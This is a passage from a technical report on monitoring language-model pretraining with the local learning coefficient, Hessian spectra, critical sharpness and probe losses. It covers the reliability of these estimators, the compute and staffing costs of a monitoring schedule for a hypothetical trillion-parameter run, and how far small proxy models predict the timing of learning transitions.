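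They repeated the language-model training from five random starting points and found the first four stages every time. In three of the five runs, stage 5 split into two stages. They drew no conclusion from this, because the estimates are noisy late in training.

This is good evidence that the method finds stages in small models, but Urdshals and colleagues found that the LLC rose smoothly throughout training in every Pythia model above 70 million parameters. The absence of plateaus might mean that stages blur together at scale. However, their checkpoints, which started at step 2,000, were also poorly placed to show the formation of induction heads, the one transition that researchers know to expect. Pythia processed about 2 million tokens per step, so if induction heads form in the window that Olsson and colleagues found, they would appear between steps 1,200 and 2,400, and most of the change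 would be over before the first measurement.

### Checks against known answers

Mathematicians can calculate the exact LLC for only a few kinds of network. The most useful are deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi derived a formula. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values in networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. The agreement held when they started from parameters found by ordinary training instead of ones constructed to be optimal. In these tests they discarded the first 90% of every chain.

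The true LLC of an image classifier is unknown, so Lau and colleagues checked whether the estimate moved in the expected direction. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the estimate and improved accuracy on new images, while the training loss reached zero in most runs. They recommend comparing LLC values only between models that share most of their settings.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that proofs of convergence for SGLD assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows as the sampler moves away from the checkpoint. Deep linear networks with two or more layers exceed this limit, because the loss of a network with *N* layers is a polynomial of degree 2*N*. An older theorem shows that the version of the sampler with exact gradients diverges when the gradient grows this fast. In practice, samplers still recover useful information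 near the checkpoint. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best was a version of SGLD that rescales the step for each parameter, much as the Adam family of optimisers does.

These checks support the estimator in networks whose output is a linear function of their input. They are much weaker evidence that it works for transformers, and nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer.

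### Compression as an independent check

Urdshals and colleagues therefore looked for a measurable quantity that should track the LLC. If a model's parameters can change a lot without raising the loss much, the model should also tolerate coarse rounding of those parameters. They limited every weight to a fixed number of evenly spaced values, a form of compression called quantisation. At each checkpoint, they found the smallest number of values that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats.

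The experiments covered Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within each model, checkpoints with a higher LLC needed finer rounding. Over a large part of training, the relationship was close to linear, with a straight line accounting for at least 98% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.98).

The figure omits all checkpoints after step 90,000 of 143,000, because the original training runs appeared to become unstable. It also omits step 90,000 for the 14-million and 70-million-parameter models, where the quantisation method failed. It shows some of the remaining checkpoints as transparent points, which are excluded from the fitted lines, but the paper does not list these checkpoints or explain why they were excluded.

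The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because both quantities mostly rise during training, and any two steadily rising curves will correlate strongly. Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting compressibility against the training step gives a similar picture. A stricter test would be to check whether compressibility also fell or levelled off when the LLC did.

Other forms of compression gave mixed results. When weight matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, compressibility mostly tracked the LLC but levelled off late in training in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Adding noise proportional to each weight gave the expected trend, but adding noise of a fixed size gave a more complicated one. Removing whole attention heads gave results too erratic to plot against the LLC.

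If compressibility tracks the LLC, a developer may not need the sampler. Measuring the loss of a sharded model after rounding its weights takes only forward passes, and finding the right coarseness would take few of them. But nobody has shown that compressibility marks stage boundaries.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, funded the project to find out whether the LLC works on larger models. Lau works at the institute, and most of the other contributors work at Timaeus, a research organisation that develops these methods.

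### Estimates that depend on the settings

Urdshals and colleagues name two main limitations. The estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings, and they probably differ from the true values by an unknown amount. For the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters, the estimates are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic.

The bowl shows how a gap can arise. They set *n*β to 30 and γ to 300. When γ is not negligible, a direction with curvature *h* contributes

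½ × *n*β*h* / (*n*β*h* + γ)

instead of ½. A direction with *h* = 1,000 still contributes 0.495, but one with *h* = 0.1 contributes only 0.005. In the bowl with loss *x*² + *y*², *h* is 2 in both directions, so the estimate would be 0.17 instead of 1. The valley would come out at 0.08 instead of ½. Both estimates are far too low, but their ratio is still correct, which is the kind of consistency that relative comparisons need.

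The estimate for the steeper bowl, 25*x*² + *y*², would be 0.5, three times as high as for the ordinary bowl, although the true LLC is the same. So an estimate with strong localisation depends on curvature. Curvature follows the learning-rate schedule closely for much of training, so some of the movement in an LLC curve could come from the schedule. Real loss landscapes are not quadratic, but a developer should check for this effect before interpreting a slow rise as growing complexity.

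The inverse temperature, β, causes similar trouble. In theory, β should be 1/log *n*, which would make *n*β about 92,000 for the language model's 1.3 million data points. Hoogland and colleagues used an *n*β of about 22 instead, because a large *n*β forces tiny steps, which require larger batches and longer chains. The choice of *n*β affects the estimate in practice, although in theory it should not. If the estimate is 100 with *n*β at 30, the sampled models' loss is on average 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's. These models are badly damaged, so the estimate describes a wide neighbourhood rather than the nearly equally good parameters in the definition.

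Another problem is that the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of pretraining has not reached one. If the sampler finds a lower loss nearby, the estimate can be negative. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training by using strong enough localisation, but they consider it an open question why this works.

### Retuning during a run

The step size affects the estimate most. The estimate is too low if the steps are too small for the chain to spread out before sampling ends, and too high if they are so large that the chain overshoots, which can also make the calculation break down. Lau and colleagues found that each size of model needs its own settings, and that larger models tend to need smaller steps and therefore more of them. Urdshals and colleagues reduced the step size from 10⁻³ in their smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ in their largest,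 but also halved the number of steps for models with a billion parameters or more. Even among five small experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), the step size varied 300-fold.

Even within a single run, settings that work at the end of training can make the sampler diverge at earlier checkpoints, as Hoogland and colleagues warn. They tuned the regression model's sampler at the final checkpoint and then checked the settings on some earlier ones.

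A developer monitoring a live run has no final checkpoint on which to tune the sampling settings. Retuning during training could itself cause a jump in the curve, while fixed settings might fail without any obvious sign. A reasonable compromise is to keep the settings fixed for long stretches and, at every change, measure several checkpoints with both the old and new settings. Lau and colleagues also suggest simple diagnostics, such as checking that the loss along each chain has levelled off.

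Tuning multiplies the compute, since trying every combination of five values for three settings takes 125 estimates, which would use about 440 GPU-hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Researchers are still revising the estimator, for example in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026).

### How small a change sampling can resolve

Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce visible plateaus. Noise is one reason smaller changes could be missed. Suppose LLC estimates from individual chains average 300, with a standard deviation of 30. Averaging four chains gives a standard error of 15, and the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of about 21. The LLC would have to change by about 42, or 14%, to stand out at two standard errors. Detecting a 1% change at the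 same threshold would take about 800 chains at each checkpoint.

Hoogland and colleagues reduce the noise by reusing the same random numbers and batches at every checkpoint, so that much of the error cancels when they compare checkpoints. This smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. It doesn't solve the other problem, which is the size of the model. An induction circuit may be a large part of what a model with 3 million parameters has learned, but a new ability in a trillion-parameter model could change the total complexity by a tiny fraction.

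Researchers can instead estimate the complexity of a smaller part of the model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a refined LLC, estimated by adding noise only to chosen weights, such as those of one attention head, or by measuring the loss on chosen data. One experiment measured the loss against the predictions of a trained one-layer transformer instead of ordinary text. An estimate for one head can show a change that the estimate for the whole model would hide. But a large model has thousands of heads, each needing its own chains, and choosing the data raises the same difficulty as choosing a probe set.

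Wang and colleagues mapped the two-layer model with susceptibilities, a finer statistic computed from the same kind of sampling. A susceptibility relates one component, such as an attention head, to one token in its context. The sampler varies only that component's weights and records both the rise in the average loss and the loss on that token minus the average loss. The susceptibility is the negative of the covariance of these two quantities. If changes that damage the head tend to raise the loss on that token more than the average loss, the susceptibility is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict that token.

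This resembles the 2RDM, except that the covariances come from deliberate noise around one checkpoint and identify the component as well as the text. With 16 heads, every token gets a list of 16 numbers, and tokens the model handles similarly get similar lists.

Wang and colleagues computed these lists at four checkpoints. A single pattern, in which all the heads tend to help or hinder a token together, accounted for about 99% of the variation at step 900 and about 95% at the end of training. The induction circuit and the space-counting structure were visible in the remainder, and both took a similar form in all four models they trained from different random starting points. A frontier model would have far more pairs of components and tokens to examine.

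## What a monitoring schedule would cost and where it would run

Each statistic takes a predictable number of passes through the model, so a developer can estimate the cost of a whole schedule before a run starts. This section uses a slightly larger version of the hypothetical run from earlier sections, with 15 trillion tokens in a million steps of 15 million tokens each. Huang and colleagues cite two real runs of about this length, DeepSeek-V3 with 14.8 trillion tokens and Kimi K2 with 15.5 trillion. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million GPU-hours for V3 at a rental cost of $5.576 million, or $2 per GPU-hour.

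The hypothetical model has a trillion parameters and trains on 10,000 chips at seven seconds a step. The run lasts 81 days and uses about 19 million chip-hours, which cost $39 million at DeepSeek's hourly rate. A forward pass counts as a third of a gradient pass. All the settings in the table are assumptions, because nobody has published a monitoring schedule for a run of this size.

| Statistic | Assumed schedule | Gradient-pass tokens | Share of run | Price |
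|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe losses, for the 2RDM | 1M tokens every 100 steps | 10,000 × 1M ÷ 3 = 3.3 billion | 0.02% | $9,000 |
| Critical sharpness | 6 full-batch forward passes every 1,000 steps | 1,000 × 6 × 15M ÷ 3 = 30 billion | 0.2% | $78,000 |
| Hessian spectrum, small sample | 100 Lanczos steps on 1M tokens at 100 checkpoints | 100 × 100 × 2 × 1M = 20 billion | 0.13% | $52,000 |
| Hessian spectrum, full batch | The same on 15M tokens | 300 billion | 2% | $780,000 |
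| LLC, 100 checkpoints | 4 chains of 1,000 steps on 1M tokens | 100 × 4 × 1,000 × 1M = 400 billion | 2.7% | $1 million |
| LLC, 1,000 checkpoints | The same | 4 trillion | 27% | $10 million |

Each share is the number of gradient-pass tokens divided by the 15 trillion tokens that training uses. A bigger model increases the compute for training and measurement proportionally, so the shares don't change. A longer run with the same number of measurements lowers them.

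### The assumptions that move each figure

The compute needed to record probe losses depends mostly on the size of the probe set. A set of 200,000 random passages would be large enough to cover an ability found in one passage in 10,000. At 500 tokens each, the passages would total 100 million tokens and raise the share of compute from 0.02% to 2.2%. Recording the losses every ten steps would raise it to 22%. The method needs very little compute only if the developer can use a small probe set.

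For critical sharpness, the interval between measurements matters most. Measuring every 100 steps instead of every 1,000 would raise the share from 0.2% to 2%. The length of each search matters less. A sudden instability could lengthen it, but Kalra and colleagues limit the doubling or halving phase to 40 iterations, which would take about a minute and a half in this run. Following the effect of training on other datasets takes more compute because each one needs its own search. Five extra datasets, with batches of the same size, would raise the share from 0.2% to 1.2%.

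The table's figure for the Hessian spectrum is 0.13% with a small sample and 2% with a large one. The evidence favours small samples, since Granziol and Juarev found that the spectrum of a 160-million-parameter model barely changed when they increased the sample from about 1,000 documents to about 30,000. But a mixture-of-experts model may need far more text to reach every expert. Total time is roughly the number of random starting vectors, times the number of Lanczos steps, times the time per step. The table assumes one starting vector, so averaging over ten would raise the small-sample figure to 1.3%.

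The LLC figure is the least certain, mainly because of the number of tokens in each chain. Urdshals and colleagues used only 26 million tokens per estimate for their largest model, about 1/150 of the 4 billion assumed here. With their settings, 100 checkpoints would take 0.02% of the run and 1,000 checkpoints would take 0.17%.

It isn't clear that a developer could use those settings on a trillion-parameter model, because a model that large would probably need longer chains. Urdshals and colleagues keep the settings fixed throughout a run, on the hypothesis that any distortion from the settings does not affect comparisons between checkpoints. Someone would have to test that hypothesis on a large model before relying on the lower figure.

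Three other choices can raise the LLC bill:

- **Tuning.** Trying 125 combinations of sampler settings at 4 billion tokens each would take 500 billion tokens, or 3.3% of the run. That is more than measuring 100 checkpoints.
- **Precision.** Running the 800 or so chains needed to detect a 1% change, at each of 100 checkpoints, would use more than five times the compute of the training run.
- **Timing.** With 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, measurements are 10,000 steps apart. Induction heads would probably form between steps 170 and 330 of this run, long before the first measurement. Placing more of the checkpoints early would help with known early events at no extra cost, but would leave larger gaps later.

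A developer need not decide in advance how many checkpoints to measure. It could save many, measure 100 of them, and go back to the others only where probe losses or critical sharpness had changed. Thirty extra LLC estimates would bring the total to about 3.5%. Storing the weights of a one-trillion-parameter model at 1,000 checkpoints, with four bytes per parameter, would take 4 petabytes.

### Whether measurement runs at the speed of training

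The percentages assume that measurement code processes text as efficiently as the training system does. Published timings allow a rough check, because multiplying the tokens processed per GPU-hour by the number of parameters active for each token approximates the work done per GPU-hour. DeepSeek-V3 has about 37 billion active parameters.

| Task | Active parameters | Token passes per GPU-hour | Work relative to DeepSeek-V3 training |
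|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 training | 37 billion | 5.3 million | 1 |
| Hessian-vector products on Qwen 32B (Granziol and Juarev) | 32 billion | 3.3 to 6.3 million | 0.5 to 1 |
| LLC estimate on Pythia 6.9B (Urdshals and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | 7.5 million | 0.26 |

The GPUs, model designs and sequence lengths differ, so only large gaps in speed are meaningful. Granziol and Juarev's products ran at 50–100% of the speed of a well-tuned training run, which supports the assumption that one product takes about as much compute as two gradient passes. The LLC code did only about a quarter as much work per GPU-hour. If that persisted at scale, the 2.7% figure would rise to about 10%. A training team could probably close much of this gap, because a sampling step is nearly the same computation as a training step.

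### Inside the training loop

The simplest way to measure is to pause training, run the measurement on the same chips, and then resume. The model is already in memory, and the results are available almost immediately. But every chip has to stop training, including any that the measurement can't fully use.

Alternatively, a smaller, separate cluster could read saved checkpoints while training continues. The table compares the two options, assuming that the separate cluster has 300 chips and that the work divides perfectly among the chips.

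| One measurement | Pause with all 10,000 chips | Total pause over the run | Time on 300 separate chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe losses | 0.2 seconds | 26 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Critical sharpness | 14 seconds | 3.9 hours | 8 minutes |
| Hessian spectrum, small sample | 1.6 minutes | 2.6 hours | 52 minutes |
| LLC | 31 minutes | 2.2 days | 17 hours |

Small samples don't divide efficiently across a large cluster. A million tokens is about 490 sequences of 2,048 tokens, fewer than one for every 20 chips. If 64 chips together hold one copy of the model, there are about 156 copies, and each would get about three sequences instead of its usual 47, but the chips would still have to exchange data for every layer. If each small gradient pass took a third of a normal step instead of a fifteenth, the spectrum's share would rise from 0.13% to 0.7% and the LLC's from 2.7% to 13%. Running the four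 LLC chains at the same time on different parts of the cluster would recover some of the lost efficiency.

Critical sharpness avoids this problem because it is measured on full batches. It also benefits most from being measured inside the training loop, where the optimiser has just computed the update direction. On another cluster, someone would have to load or rebuild that direction. Rebuilding it with 100 full-batch steps at each of 1,000 checkpoints would add 10% to the run's compute.

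Probe losses are also best measured inside the training loop, because measuring them outside it every 100 steps would mean saving 10,000 checkpoints, about 40 petabytes of weights. Many training teams already pause to compute the loss on held-out text, so probe losses would be a small addition to that routine.

The Hessian-vector product is riskier to run on live weights, because it shifts them in place. If a chip failed halfway through, the weights would stay shifted and engineers would have to reload the model. Granziol and Juarev's procedure also accumulates its result in the memory that normally holds the training gradients, so it would have to run after the optimiser has used them.

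### On a separate cluster

Running the measurements on a separate cluster would avoid pausing training but delay the results. In this schedule, the LLC, the small-sample spectrum and critical sharpness together take 3% of the run's compute, so 300 chips running continuously would just keep up. Results for each LLC checkpoint would arrive at least 17 hours late, after training had advanced about 9,000 steps. Getting them in two hours would take about 2,600 chips, which would sit idle for most of the day unless they had other work.

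Memory also sets a minimum number of chips. Each LLC chain needs the weights, a copy of the checkpoint, the gradient and a running average that the sampler uses to rescale its steps. At two bytes per number, these take about 8 terabytes per chain. If each chip has 100 gigabytes available, 300 chips have 30 terabytes, enough for two or three chains at a time, so the chains would have to take turns.

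The 100-step spectrum doesn't fit on the 300 chips. Its 200 terabytes of stored vectors need at least 2,000 chips, although the computation would use them for only about eight minutes per checkpoint. Ten Lanczos steps without stored vectors would fit.

Moving the model to a separate cluster also requires resharding, because the run saves its checkpoint in slices that match the layout of its 10,000 chips, and a 300-chip cluster needs a different layout. Each of the 300 chips has to collect pieces from many files and assemble them correctly, including the components that several chips hold as identical copies. A checkpoint with 32-bit weights and AdamW's two running averages would take up 12 terabytes. Loading it at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second would take 20 minutes, longer than the eight-minute sharpness measurement. The LLC needs only the weights, so loading would add about seven minutes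 to a 17-hour job.

On these figures, developers should compute probe losses and critical sharpness in the training loop, and LLC estimates and Hessian spectra on a separate cluster. The delay matters less for the slower statistics because developers would use them mainly to investigate past events. Copying an unreleased model's weights to a second cluster gives attackers another place to steal them from, so that cluster needs the same security as the first.

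A developer that keeps spare machines ready to replace failed ones could run LLC estimates on them in the meantime, provided the sampler saves its progress often enough to survive interruptions.

### Mixed precision

Training systems commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for updates and round it to 16 bits for each forward and backward pass. DeepSeek used an 8-bit format for part of DeepSeek-V3's training.

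LLC sampling is fairly robust to this rounding. In Urdshals and colleagues' largest model, the noise at each step had a typical size of about 0.002 before the sampler rescaled it for each parameter. That is about 30 times the gap between neighbouring bf16 numbers near 0.01, so most of the noise would survive rounding. Critical sharpness is more vulnerable because its trial steps are about the size of ordinary training updates, many of which are small enough for rounding to change or remove.

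Hessian-vector products are the most vulnerable, because in a trillion-parameter model the small shifts that Granziol and Juarev used would mostly round away.

A developer could try a much larger shift or run the passes in 32-bit arithmetic. On Nvidia's H100, peak speed for 32-bit matrix multiplication is about a fifteenth of the 16-bit speed, so the small-sample spectrum would use about 2% of the run instead of 0.13%. Even 32-bit arithmetic might not be enough, because the shift is also close to the limit of 32-bit numbers. A larger shift would take no extra compute, but someone would have to check that the result still measures local curvature.

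### Restarts

Training runs sometimes roll back to an earlier checkpoint, and a monitoring schedule has to account for this. The K2 team's longest rollback was 4,217 steps. With probe losses recorded every 100 steps, it would have left about 42 records from a discarded version of the model. The 2RDM would treat the difference between the two versions as a change during training, and could show a spike.

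The monitoring software therefore has to delete records from abandoned steps or label each record with the branch of the run it came from. The same problem arises on a separate cluster, which, with a 17-hour delay, could spend most of a day analyzing a checkpoint that the run had already abandoned. The result might still help an engineer investigate the failure, but it would not belong in the model's history.

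If a run restarts from a checkpoint 4,217 steps back, it repeats four measurements of critical sharpness and 42 of probe losses, which adds almost nothing to the bill. A bigger concern is that new monitoring code could crash the run, which is a good reason to test it on smaller runs and to let training continue if a measurement fails.

### Engineering labour

For several of these statistics, staff would cost more than compute. The compute for probe losses, critical sharpness and the small-sample spectrum would cost about $140,000 in total. If an experienced engineer costs a developer $1 million a year, including benefits and overheads, one year of that engineer's time would cost about seven times as much. In a training run ten times as expensive, the compute would cost more than the engineer.

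Some statistics would take much more work to monitor than others. Recording probe losses is a small change to existing code, and Kalra and colleagues have published their code for critical sharpness. Hessian-vector products would need to be tested with any method of splitting the model other than FSDP. The LLC needs a sampler that works with the training system, and someone experienced enough to tell a bad setting from a real change. Few people have that experience, and the training team would have to update the code whenever the model design changed.

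Reading the results also takes staff time and, unlike development, recurs with every run. If one person spent half their time examining the curves during an 81-day run, it would cost about $110,000 at the same assumed rate, more than the compute for critical sharpness.

### Set against what developers already spend

Most of this schedule would be a small disruption compared with training faults. The K2 team's longest rollback discarded 0.9% of its pretraining steps, more than four times the share that measuring critical sharpness would use. Measuring the LLC at 100 checkpoints would use about as much compute as three such rollbacks. A full set of in-loop LLC estimates would delay the hypothetical run by about two days, whereas loss spikes reportedly added 30 days to one 65-billion-parameter run. Structural monitoring could make up for the compute and time it uses only if it prevented some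 of these losses, and nobody has shown that it would.

Developers also spend much more on compute than their final training runs cost. According to the research institute Epoch AI, final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% for the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, also Chinese, or about 12% for MiniMax without its Hailuo models.

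For OpenAI, this implies about $480 million for final runs. If the whole sum had been spent on runs with the monitoring schedule above, LLC estimates at 100 checkpoints would have cost about $13 million, or 0.26% of R&D compute. For MiniMax, the share would have been 0.6%. The 27% schedule would have taken only 2.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute, but $128 million would have been hard to justify for a statistic that has not revealed stage boundaries in large models.

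Budgets have grown since then. Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models, according to figures from The Information that Epoch AI compiled. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, or about $110 million a day. At that rate, the $1 million LLC schedule for the hypothetical run equals about 14 minutes of spending. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they reflect the money available to the company rather than a research team's budget.

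Evaluation spending would be the most useful comparison for the cost of structural monitoring, because capability evaluations compete for the same safety budget. Epoch AI divides company spending into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, with no separate category for evaluation. For Anthropic, Epoch AI can't separate staff costs either, and staff probably account for much of the cost of evaluation.

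The work that monitoring displaces depends on which chips it uses. If it runs inside the training loop, each pause delays the developer's most important run and everything planned to follow it. If it runs on a separate cluster, the chips would come from the pool that researchers use for experiments, which takes up most of R&D compute. On the 2024 figures, the 100-checkpoint LLC schedule would displace about 0.3% of OpenAI's other R&D work. That share is small, but Anthropic has been seeking more compute to keep up with demand for its models, and researchers at such a company would have other uses for 300 chips over 81 days.

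## Predicting a large run's transitions from small trial runs

Before a large run, developers train proxies, which are smaller and cheaper versions of the model, to predict how the large one will behave. These experiments use chips that could otherwise go to structural monitoring, but they could also make that monitoring more useful. If proxies went through the same transitions as the large model, in the same order and at predictable times, a developer could use them to decide where in the large run to measure closely and what a healthy curve should look like.

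Small runs have a good record of predicting suitable training settings and some instabilities. There is much weaker evidence that they can predict when abilities or internal structures will appear.

### Transferring settings between sizes

Developers can't afford to tune a frontier run by trial and error. The learning rate is one of the most important settings, and trying seven rates on the hypothetical $39 million run would cost about $270 million. Developers test learning rates on small models instead, but the best rate usually falls as models grow.

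One reason is the width of a layer, *n*, which is the number of values it passes on. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit in the next layer adds up *n* inputs, each multiplied by its own weight. Since the optimiser picks the sign of every change to push the output the same way, one step moves the output by about

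*n* × η × (typical size of an input).

With 1,000 inputs of size 1 and η = 0.001, the output moves by about 1. With 8,000 inputs it moves by about 8, which could easily destabilise training.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, compensates for this. It divides the learning rate of such layers by the increase in width (a factor of 8 in this case) and has separate rules for the initial weights and for the first and last layers. Every layer should then learn as fast as it can without its outputs blowing up, so a developer can find the best learning rate on a narrow model and use it on a wide one. Later extensions add rules for the number of layers, the penalty on large weights and the length of training. For example, if the large model has four times as many layers, one rule cuts each layer's contribution to a quarter.

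A simpler alternative is to find the best learning rate at several small sizes and fit a formula. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this with mixture-of-experts models of 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data, they found that the best rate was proportional to

*N*^(−0.22) × *D*^(−0.35).

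By this formula, a model ten times as large needs about 60% of the learning rate, and a run ten times as long needs about 45%. Zhou and colleagues compared the formula with an extended version of μP on models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, and the formula gave better models at both sizes. The margin was modest. At the end of training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 43.5% on a broad test of knowledge with the formula and 42.2% with extended μP. They did not test how far beyond 12 billion parameters either method would work.

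Proxies can also predict overall performance. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites one developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from proxies trained with 1,000 times less compute. At that ratio, a proxy for the hypothetical run would cost about $39,000. But someone has to train a larger model to check how far such predictions extend.

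### Predicting instabilities

Small transformers don't usually develop the instabilities that large ones have at ordinary learning rates, but Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2024 that some of them appear when small transformers are trained at high learning rates. Engineers can therefore test a remedy on a small model without risking a large run.

*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) applies the same idea to low-precision number formats. The researchers train a very small synthetic model, reset it to its initial weights, and train it again with low-precision arithmetic. They choose its size and training settings to avoid instabilities that would occur even at full precision, so any that remain probably come from the number format. The model reproduces many of the qualitative behaviours of large-scale training. Huang and colleagues' monitor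 of rounding errors needs the same kind of paired runs.

Some evidence also suggests that stability carries over along with the settings. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports tests of mixture-of-experts models at four depths, from 8 to 20, with the same transferred learning rate. All six measures of stability stayed within bounds as depth grew. One of them, which rises when the router's scores explode, peaked at 56 in the shallowest model and 33 in the deepest. A developer who set a limit for this measure using the small model would have had some margin in the large one.

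Zhou and colleagues found that, under standard settings, attention scores did not blow up as their models got wider. The scores blew up only when they removed QK-Norm, a component that rescales queries and keys before the model compares them. So a proxy should have the same architecture as the planned model, and older findings about instability may not apply to newer designs.

They also found that the model's internal quantities, especially the attention scores, changed much more as training data increased than as the model grew. A small proxy trained on only some of the tokens could therefore miss a problem that would appear if it were trained on the full number.

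### Phases recur in the same order

Broad phases of learning recur across many language models. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including transformer, Mamba and RWKV models. At each checkpoint, it compared the model's word probabilities with three simple statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding few words in the training data, and how similar it is in meaning to its context.

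Every model went through the same three phases. Its predictions first moved towards the overall frequencies of words, then towards the frequencies of five-word sequences. After that, change slowed and the pattern began to stabilise. At their peak, the three statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in predictions, depending on the model.

*Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (Du and Tanaka-Ishii, 2025) identifies three stages of training using a different statistic. It counts how often a model's predictions at one point in a text nearly match its predictions at another, and measures how quickly that count grows as the threshold for a match loosens. The value dropped while models learned which words tend to appear next to each other, rose as they learned longer-range patterns, and then slowly declined. The loss fell throughout, so it did not reveal these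 stages. The statistic needs little more than forward passes, which would make it practical for monitoring. The full sequence is clear only in the Pythia models, because the other models studied have no early checkpoints.

The smallest Pythia models later departed from this pattern. Near the end of training, the statistic jumped in the models with 14 million and 160 million parameters as their accuracy at repeating a sequence of symbols dropped. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports a similar loss in the 70-million-parameter model, whose score for induction heads fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. A baseline built from very small models might therefore include losses of ability that a large model would not have.

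These phases are too general to help a safety team much. The best example of an ordered sequence for one specific ability is how models learn to answer questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained models with 163 million parameters and worked out which strategy best explained their answers at each checkpoint. The models first picked the country that the training data mentioned more often. Then they picked either the first or the last country named in the question. Finally, they learned to compare the areas.

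The same order largely held in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues found that word frequency was the 32-billion-parameter model's leading strategy at the first checkpoint in 15 of the 18 versions of the task they tested. In some versions the model skipped a phase, and in some it struggled to learn the correct method at all.

Accuracy alone would have been a poor guide to these changes. The 13-billion-parameter model was 68.2% accurate both after 17 billion tokens, long before it learned to compare the values, and at about 1 trillion tokens, when the correct method was emerging.

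### Timing is less regular

Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the Open-GPT2 model with 345 million parameters went through them later than the one with 117 million. Counting tokens instead of steps did not explain the timing any better. Models that processed about half a million tokens per step generally entered the phases in fewer steps than the Pythia models, which processed about 2 million.

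Induction heads show the same irregularity across model families. Howe tested whether models could continue repeated random sequences. All five Pythia models in the comparison, which had 70 million to 410 million parameters, gained the ability at about 2.1 billion tokens. Ai2's first OLMo model gained it between 8 billion and 12 billion tokens, and OLMo-2 between 1 billion and 21 billion. The first OLMo model's change came later than Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, though they measured the change differently. In the hypothetical run, 8 to 12 billion tokens would put the change at steps 530 to 800.

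Batch size and context length (the number of tokens in each training sequence) explain part of the difference. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula in which the number of tokens needed for induction heads to emerge is a product of powers of batch size and context length. The researchers repeated six combinations with three random seeds, numbers that set a model's initial weights and other random choices. The timing varied little between seeds, and the formula fitted well each time. But the largest batch in those six had 512 sequences, while a 15-million-token batch contains about 7,300 sequences of 2,048 tokens. A developer would need to test the formula at larger batch sizes before using it to decide when to save checkpoints.

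### A transition that the smaller models never reached

A more serious problem than irregular timing is that small models can fail to learn an ability that larger ones learn. Chan and colleagues found that only the larger two of the four OLMo-2 models learned to compare the areas of countries, though all four were trained on natural text alone.

| OLMo-2 model | Tokens in first stage of pretraining | Tokens per step | Correct method emerges |
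|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 4.0 trillion | 2.1 million | never |
| 7B | 3.9 trillion | 4.2 million | never |
| 13B | 5.0 trillion | 8.4 million | about 1 trillion tokens |
| 32B | 5.0 trillion | 8.4 million | about 400 billion tokens |

Suppose a developer had only the two successes and assumed that the transition point *T* follows a power of the model's size *N*. The exponent would be

log(0.4 / 1) / log(32 / 13) ≈ −1.0,

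so doubling the size would halve the number of tokens needed. The fitted law puts the transition at about 1.9 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 14 trillion for the 1-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's failure is consistent with the law, because its training ended long before 14 trillion tokens. The other model trained for twice as long as the law required and still did not learn the task.

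Imprecise timing can't explain the law's failure. The exponent would have to be about −2.2 for the transition in the 7-billion-parameter model to fall after 3.9 trillion tokens. The transition in the 32-billion-parameter model would then fall at about 140 billion tokens, well before the 400 billion at which Chan and colleagues observed it.

Chan and colleagues conclude that the smaller models lack the capacity to learn the task from the few relevant examples in natural text. That is the most natural reading, but the two models that learned the task also used batches at least twice as large. There was also only one run of each size, so the 7-billion-parameter model might have failed by chance.

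Suppose the developer had trained only the two smaller models as proxies. It would have seen the frequency and position phases but not a third, and it would have been wrong to conclude that its 32-billion-parameter model would not learn the task either. The absence of a transition in a proxy is therefore weak evidence that the large model won't have one. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* makes the general point that researchers can't study an emergent behaviour in proxies below the size at which it starts to emerge. This is a serious limitation for safety, because a developer most wants warning of abilities that no smaller model has had.

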